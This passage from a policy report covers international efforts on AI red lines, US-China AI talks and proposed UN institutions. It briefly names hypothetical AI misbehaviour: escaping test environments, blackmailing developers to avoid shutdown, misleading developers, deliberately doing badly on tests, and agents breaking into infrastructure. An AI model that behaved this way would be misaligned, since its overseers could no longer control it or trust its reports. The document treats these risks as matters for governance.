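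The Chinese participants had some access to their government. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the group presented its list to senior Chinese officials in Beijing, who responded enthusiastically. Another meeting in July 2025 produced a "Shanghai Consensus" that again called for red lines, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group. But the scientists could not make commitments for any government. Several of them also sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a list of research priorities coordinated by Casper and Mindermann (2026). Its contributors took part only as individuals.

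### The Global Call and its deadline

The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have since signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, according to the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories also include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate.

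The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. It gives examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on social scoring and on systems that copy themselves without permission, and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. That probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also means that signing did not commit any of the 300 signatories to a specific red line.

Governments were still far from an enforceable agreement by the autumn of 2026. The campaign's timetable was less ambitious than its appeal. The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define a fuller set in Geneva in July, and that a UN resolution or a group of ministers would invite or launch treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Its account of progress up to mid-2026 describes workshops and meetings with diplomats from over twenty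 countries, but no government decision to adopt red lines. On autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, states have given themselves until 2028 to write a text that may not be binding.

The campaign says that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because people who attend a workshop on red lines have usually read the existing lists. One of the workshops, held in London with 76 experts from 16 countries, also produced a slightly different list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) adds AI control of critical infrastructure, as well as human rights and justice. It cautions that its specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

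In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a separate appeal that went further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do this safely. Hinton signed it, as did Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

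### The UN human-rights chief

In his opening speech to the UN Human Rights Council in September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to unite around "agreed red lines" as a minimum (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He also wanted independent verification. He did not list the lines, but he said an AI system was too powerful if it escaped its test environment or blackmailed its developers to avoid being switched off. A week later he wrote an open letter urging governments to make companies report serious incidents and to verify what their systems can do, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

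Türk addressed the countries that can stop a company, but his argument for the red lines may be less helpful because he wanted governments to judge AI risks primarily by their effect on human rights. China and the United States could agree that an AI system should not escape even if they disagreed about human rights, and a treaty that required agreement on both would be harder to sign. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that governments were already bringing competing AI proposals to the Council.

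### Evidence that values differ

The largest study of moral differences about AI is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Their website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose whom it would kill, for example two elderly pedestrians or one young passenger. The researchers varied the victims' number, age, sex, fitness, social status and other features to estimate how much each mattered. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

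Most people preferred to save humans over pets, many lives over few, and the young over the old. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had a weaker preference for saving the young. The Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence, where people had a stronger preference for saving women and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. The clusters differed mostly in how strong these preferences were, not in their direction.

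The sample was not representative, because visitors chose to take part, they needed internet access, and many were young, educated men. The design may also have created some of the preferences it measured, since visitors could not say that the car should ignore who the victims were. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in a follow-up published in 2020, and most chose to have the car ignore features such as sex and social status.

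The dilemmas are also a poor guide to red lines. Red lines concern outcomes that almost nobody wants, so disagreements about how to distribute harm matter less. For example, a Frenchman and a Japanese woman may disagree about which pedestrian a self-driving car should spare, but neither wants a stranger to hack the car.

Written principles show more agreement, at least in their vocabulary. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. The guidelines differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered and who should act on them. Transparency could mean publishing source code or merely telling customers that a company uses AI. More than a third of the guidelines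 came from the United States and Britain, and the researchers searched in European languages, so their sample probably understated the differences.

### What people say about regulation

Recent surveys used more representative samples. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China and the United States, between late 2024 and January 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and 76 per cent expected international laws. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich countries did.

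The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, not including China. Across these countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Respondents could also say they felt both equally. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 53 per cent trusted the EU, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

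These answers suggest that the public would welcome international rules but would not want a rival to write them. They do not show what people would give up for such rules, because neither survey asked whether respondents would accept foreign inspectors in their country's data centres or slower progress than a rival's.

### Cooperating without shared values

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that countries can cooperate on AI without agreeing on deeper values. Their team included researchers in Britain and China, among them Yi Zeng, who later signed the Global Call. They thought mistrust and misunderstanding between East Asia and the West were bigger obstacles than moral disagreement, and gave Western misconceptions about Chinese social credit as an example.

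ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that countries do not need common rules on matters such as online speech, as long as they cooperate where one country's AI could harm others. They also argued that countries that do need a common rule can often reach what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which they accept the same rule for different reasons. They recommended modest ways to reduce misunderstanding, such as translating key documents and holding conferences alternately on different continents.

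Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked a related question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). If people disagree about morality, whose values should AI systems follow? Gabriel thought that trying to find the one true morality and build it into machines would let some people impose their beliefs on everyone else. He looked instead for principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair, and discussed three ways to find them:

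1. Look for an overlapping consensus, in Rawls's sense, on principles that many moral traditions already support. Human rights are the obvious candidate.
2. Imagine people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own country, wealth or beliefs. Gabriel suggested that they would want AI to be safe and under human control, because any of them might turn out to be a victim.
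3. Combine people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure. The result then depends on who may vote and how the votes count.

The veil of ignorance most clearly supports red lines against catastrophe. Someone who did not know whether they would be American, Chinese or Nigerian would have little reason to let any country risk a pandemic. But real governments know which country they represent, and one that expects to win a race for powerful AI may accept risks it would reject behind the veil.

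One objection to both arguments is that they do not resolve conflicts of interest. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recognised political competition as a barrier, but translations and conferences do little to remove it. American and Soviet leaders both feared nuclear war, but their countries still built tens of thousands of warheads.

Another objection is that standards every state can accept may be weaker than safety requires. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A ban acceptable to every state may forbid only what no state wanted to do, as would a ban based on China's definition of autonomous weapons.

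Disagreements over values can also return when negotiators have to set a numerical limit on risk. Everyone agrees that AI should not help cause a pandemic. But a model that makes a biological attack slightly easier may also speed up the search for a malaria vaccine, and a country that loses thousands of children a year to malaria might accept more risk than one that loses none.

### Eight candidates

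These standards appear on one or more of the lists or in similar proposals. The obstacles and the answers about definition and checking are judgements based on the cases so far.

| Candidate | Who has endorsed it | Main obstacle | Can a breach be defined? | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | The United States, China, Britain and France | Distrust | Mostly, but hurried approval of a computer's advice is a grey area | Hardly, because command systems are secret |
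| No help with mass-casualty weapons | IDAIS; some developers in their own policies | Interests: the same knowledge serves medicine | Only with a threshold | Partly, by testing models |
| No unauthorised access or self-copying by AI systems | IDAIS | Interests: companies want independent agents, and spies want hacking tools | Yes for an act, less easily for an ability | Partly, from records that the developer holds |
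| People can always shut a system down | Experts and campaign groups, since 2018 | Interests: nobody can recall a published model | Yes on the developer's computers, no for copies elsewhere | Partly, through drills |
| Developers report serious incidents | IDAIS; Türk | Distrust: reports reveal weaknesses to rivals | Yes, with a list of incidents | Poorly, if no outsider notices the incident |
| Testing before deployment | IDAIS; Finland and 32 other countries | Interests: cost and delay | Yes, if a standard names the tests | Fairly well, by repeating them |
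| No mass surveillance or social scoring | UNESCO's members in 2021 | Values, and governments' interest in control | Not without agreed definitions | Hardly, because agencies work in secret |
| No superintelligence before it is shown safe | Signatories of the 2025 statement | Interests and distrust | Poorly: there is no agreed test for "superintelligence" or "safe" | Large training runs perhaps, new ideas no |

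Differences in values are the main obstacle to agreement only on mass surveillance and social scoring. These practices are also the least directly linked to catastrophic failure, so a first agreement aimed at preventing catastrophe may do better to leave out bans on them. Human-rights groups could fairly object that this compromise would leave people living under that surveillance unprotected.

The rule on nuclear weapons is the easiest to accept, because no leader wants to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, it may change little. A breach could also be very hard to detect. For example, a warning system might report incoming missiles and recommend a counter-attack, with only six minutes for a president to approve it. The president would still make the decision, but might have little real choice except to follow the recommendation.

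The rule against self-copying is popular, but it needs a more careful definition. Engineers routinely let software create extra copies of itself when a website gets busy. Banning only "unauthorised" copying is meant to allow this, but it would also let a company make any self-copying legal by authorising it in advance. IDAIS required human help as well as approval, which would close that gap but might also ban ordinary automation. Unauthorised access is easier to define, because most countries already punish people for entering computers without the owner's permission.

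A shutdown rule resembles the "termination principle" of the *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2018), which hundreds of experts have endorsed. That principle obliges an organisation to switch off a system that people can no longer control. Inspectors could watch a company stop its model, but they would learn only that it stopped that day. A model capable of misleading its developers might behave differently if it could run on other computers.

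Polls have found high public support for a ban on superintelligence. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Neither the United States nor China has accepted such a ban, and if they did, either might gain an enormous advantage by running a secret programme.

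Nations are more likely to accept requirements for incident reporting and testing. Companies already do both to some extent, and neither requires a government to give up a weapon or abandon a race. But neither is a red line, because a company could test a model, discover that it helps people make viruses, report this honestly and release the model anyway. To prevent that, the treaty would also have to state which test results forbid release, so negotiators would have to choose a threshold.

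### One red line as a treaty article

Suppose negotiators turn the Beijing line on weapons into law. They limit it to biological weapons, because these need the least equipment, and begin with this draft:

> Each Party shall prohibit the release of any AI model that substantially increases a person's ability to make a biological weapon.

Delegates would first ask what "release" covers. A company could keep a dangerous model for its own staff, and a thief could copy the model's files. The article would therefore need to cover internal use, or at least require companies to guard the files.

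The definition of "a person" is just as important. A model might help a student a great deal even if it teaches a professor of virology nothing new. Non-experts are the larger group, and most governments would probably want to protect against them, so the text might specify people with no laboratory training. That wording would not cover a model that helps an expert make a virus worse than any in nature.

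To measure "substantially", testers could give two groups of novices the same laboratory tasks, using a harmless virus, and let only one group use the model. If 2 of 100 people succeeded without the model and 5 of 100 with it, the company would say that the model adds only three percentage points, while its critics would say that it makes success two and a half times as likely. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Under the usual statistical standards, testers would need nearly 600 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and the company might have a newer model before they finished.

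The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If the treaty lets each model add up to three points to what people can do with existing tools, one company can raise the success rate from 2 to 5 per cent, a rival can raise it to 8 and another to 11. None of them breaks the rule, although novices are now more than five times as likely to succeed. A second draft might therefore read:

> Each Party shall prohibit the release or internal use of any AI model that fails a test approved by the standards body. A model fails if people without laboratory training, using it with its safeguards removed, have a success rate on the reference tasks more than three percentage points above that of people using only tools available on 1 January 2025.

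This is precise enough to enforce, but the details create new disputes. Banning internal use would stop even the developer's safety staff from studying a dangerous model, so the article would need to exempt them, and a company could abuse that exemption. Somebody must choose the reference tasks and keep them secret, or developers could train their models to fail them. A model might also deliberately do badly in the tests.

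The phrase "with its safeguards removed" would cause a more political argument. Leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own computers, where they can refuse dangerous requests and block suspicious users. Many Chinese developers publish their models' files, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Testing every model without safeguards would seem unfair to the American companies, whose customers never use one in that state, but if safeguards were left on, published models could pass and users could soon remove the protection. Testing each model in the form people can obtain makes technical sense, but would put most of the burden on China.

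There is no special scientific reason to choose three points either. If a country's best model scored four, its delegates would have a reason to ask for five, while a rival whose model scored two might prefer three. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong warns that verification cannot take all the politics out of AI, including the choice of where to place red lines. Even the definition of an autonomous weapon was still in dispute in 2025, eleven years into the Geneva talks, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

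## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese leaders first agreed on a red line for AI on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to an American account, they also agreed in November that people should be involved in military decisions. None of these understandings is a treaty, so either state can drop them.

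### The nuclear statement of 2024

The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says they exchanged views on how each side manages the risks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules.

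Six months later Biden and Xi met in Lima, and each government published its own account. The American text affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese text contains the same commitment. Both also call for prudence in developing military AI.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not define human control, keep AI out of warning systems or provide for any checks. A president who hurriedly approved a computer's advice would still comply. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and want the two sides to identify red lines that both can accept.

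### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Then Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced on gov.cn, the government's website, that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue.

The first round of AI talks took place in September during trade talks in the United States. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. China's commerce ministry intends to continue the AI talks through the same trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This lets senior officials who meet often discuss AI, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the safety talks.

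After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry described both in almost the same words but called the technology AI instead of super intelligence.

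"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Most researchers use the term only for AI that greatly outperforms people, but the dialogue is not limited to such systems. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, though Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, they still have to settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told the account that the two sides had left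 specific issues for November because time had been short in September.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters the same day that the two sides had held technical-level conversations but he had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). The two governments set the next round for 27 November, eight days after their leaders met in Shenzhen, according to United Daily News. Neither government is known to have announced a result.

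### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA.

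The official Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua attributes this position to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but China could later say that it accepted only Xi's general principle.

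Bessent's broad version would require a person to be involved when a drone searching an area for tanks chose a target, but his narrow version would not apply, because destroying one tank is hardly a major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a computer's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

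That day, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What neither side has offered

Trump had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. That position is compatible with his support for guardrails if he objects to other countries making rules for American companies but would accept a few that he and Xi had set. It is harder to reconcile with guardrails that slow anyone down. In September, before Xi's visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

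Chinese officials have been more favourable to regulation than that, but they have not offered a slowdown either. When the foreign ministry announced the dialogue, it spoke of promoting AI's development as well as governing it better. A slowdown would be a particularly bad deal for China while it is behind, because it would preserve the American lead.

Bessent regards that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks. The United States therefore restricts the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. The best chip China can get with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said China had ordered few. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to rented computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to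 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The two countries also disagree about copying AI models. In a technique called distillation, engineers put many questions to a strong model and train a cheaper one on its answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this with OpenAI's models. American companies regard this as theft of expensive work, and a copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Domino Theory, warns that publicly portraying Chinese progress as the product of illicit extraction will make technical talks on safety harder.

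Domino Theory also reports a proposal by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby to loosen chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. This would give China a reason to accept limits, but the United States could not take back chips already sold if China broke the pact. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) instead recommends excluding export controls from negotiations and exchanging technical advice on shared dangers such as cyber-attacks. This approach is easier to start, but it gives neither government anything in return for a promise that requires sacrifice.

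### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders took hours to send, decode and translate messages that might have prevented a nuclear war. The following June, they agreed to set up a direct link. It was a pair of teleprinter lines between Washington and Moscow, with a radio link in reserve, though it is popularly thought of as a red telephone. The negotiators preferred writing because leaders could misunderstand each other on the telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and promised to deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly. Operators tested the line every hour.

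Neither government had to give up a weapon or trust the other's intentions. They encrypted messages with random keys that were each used only once, so neither had to reveal its secret encryption methods. The link survived the rest of the Cold War because it cost little to maintain and both governments feared an accidental war.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, so Kosygin could compare the message with what they saw.

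Messages sent over an AI channel might be much harder to check. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche describes AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and asks how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. The United States would always report a real accident, but would also claim an accident after 80 per cent of attacks. Its claim would therefore raise the probability of an accident from 50 to only about 56 per cent (0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8]). If the United States also sent records that it could forge in only 10 per cent of attacks, the probability would rise to about 91 per cent (0.5 /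 [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1]). The records would do more to calm a crisis than a fast connection between the two governments, but they could also reveal how the company's model works.

The new AI channel could also fail because nobody answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had official telephone links by then. American officials want to talk early in a crisis to prevent escalation, while Chinese officials have sometimes made talking conditional on better behaviour by the other side.

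### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following each other closely and practising attacks. Ships collided, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop this behaviour from starting a war.

The agreement required captains following another ship to keep clear of it. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each navy had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. The naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and delegations of officers met every year to review them.

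Serious incidents became rarer, although relations were also improving in the early 1970s. The agreement lasted because it did not limit either fleet and each navy wanted to protect its own ships. Crews could usually see a breach themselves. The annual meetings took place away from the press and continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was better at restraining reckless captains than at preventing confrontations that resulted from government policy. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships near Crimea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

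Instructions of this kind might require developers to keep test agents off the public internet, or to tell their government within hours if one escaped. A government could still hide an incident that no outsider had noticed, so reporting would be most reliable when agents had reached foreign computers.

### A first step or a substitute?

Both Cold War agreements required only a shared fear of accidents. David Edelman describes the present talks in roughly the same way in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), saying they rest on mutual interest rather than trust. The topics Bessent has suggested fit this description. They include uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

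Rules agreed between two countries have sometimes spread to others. Several other Western navies signed their own incidents-at-sea agreements with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese ones, adopted a non-binding code with similar rules. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and nearly every state eventually joined it. An AI standard could spread the same way. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so other governments would have good reason to adopt tests that both countries already used.

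The nuclear treaty also gives those governments reason to be cautious. It let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the others promised not to acquire any. An AI agreement between the two leading countries might likewise protect their lead, and it could reduce the pressure on them to accept inspectors or give anyone else a vote. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

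The two governments disagree about what the dialogue should become. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Three days after the White House announced it, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI globally. The ministry's spokesperson answered that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

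American policy makes the bilateral talks more likely to replace a wider standard than to lead to one, at least under Trump. A later government could still open the results to other countries, provided they included something specific to adopt. "Human control" would offer very little, and a published definition of a serious incident, with a deadline for reporting it, would be far more useful. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they agreed on that, other countries could require the same of any company that wanted to sell there.

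## The proposed UN institution for frontier AI

Most of the push for a wider institution has come from governments of countries without a leading AI developer. Between September and November 2026, several of these governments and UN Secretary-General António Guterres made three proposals, ranging from shared principles to a treaty.

### Three proposals in nine weeks

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution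 that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes this as a call for binding oversight by governments. But the original text does not contain the word "binding", and a state can explore an institution without agreeing to one.

The first signatories were leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Clubic's count of Finland and 32 other countries probably includes the Commission. The United States and China did not sign at the launch (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent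 identity and accountability?*).

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. His models were the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for oversight. According to Biometric Update, these are separate jobs that need different institutions. Balakrishnan wanted to start with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to open negotiations on such a convention.

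Guterres made his proposal that day at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The proposed elements include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

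Three days earlier his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had told reporters that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, but that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. An overseer needs the power to demand information, and neither Gill nor Guterres explained who would grant it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything in Bridgetown. The organisers had also left military AI off the agenda.

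### The bodies that already exist

In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The panel's forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus*.

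The consensus ended when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the experts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

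According to the United Nations, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm on its own or through malicious users. The panel assesses existing research, so it depends largely on what companies choose to publish. It cannot demand an unreleased model or a developer's internal test results.

Stokel-Walker reports that delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI.

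Several governments have also set up national institutes that test advanced models. Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these institutes in 2024. The founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The institutes have run joint exercises, including tests of AI agents in several languages. They have more technical skill than the UN panel, but they depend on companies' cooperation unless national law gives them a right of access.

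China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and suggested the city for its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang warned there that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The plan emphasised development, shared technology and help for poorer countries. It also mentioned common rules and standards, but did not describe inspections or limits on frontier models. The organisation might compete with a UN body for the support of governments that care more about getting AI than about restraining it.

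### What companies promised in Paris

The most detailed commitments of the autumn came from a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were not on the original list. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

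Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build shutdown mechanisms for models under their control. The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's convention may leave out. Governments promised to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results.

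The declaration's weakest wording is on independent evaluation. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that now shows evaluators very little could claim that it already complies. The declaration also has no penalties. But a future standards body could turn its promises on shutdown and internal use into requirements, and the nine companies that made those promises would find it awkward to argue that they can't be met.

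### The UN calendar

The General Assembly plans to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, according to Biometric Update. The organisers want it to build support for the second Global Dialogue, scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will lead the preparations.

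They will consult governments about "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* shows that an earlier draft would have had governments negotiate a declaration instead. The results of these consultations will inform a review of the UN's digital policy. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped to create the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that members can review and perhaps strengthen both bodies only in 2027 or 2028.

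Any member can propose a resolution sooner, and Russia has done so. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved its draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Norway opposed it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

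Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft anticipated a separate review. The vote was not on safety rules, but the United States and Norway, which disagree about whether the world needs an AI institution, both voted against a text that China supported. Negotiators working on such an institution would face the same divisions.

### Five designs

The proposals borrow from several kinds of institution, with very different powers.

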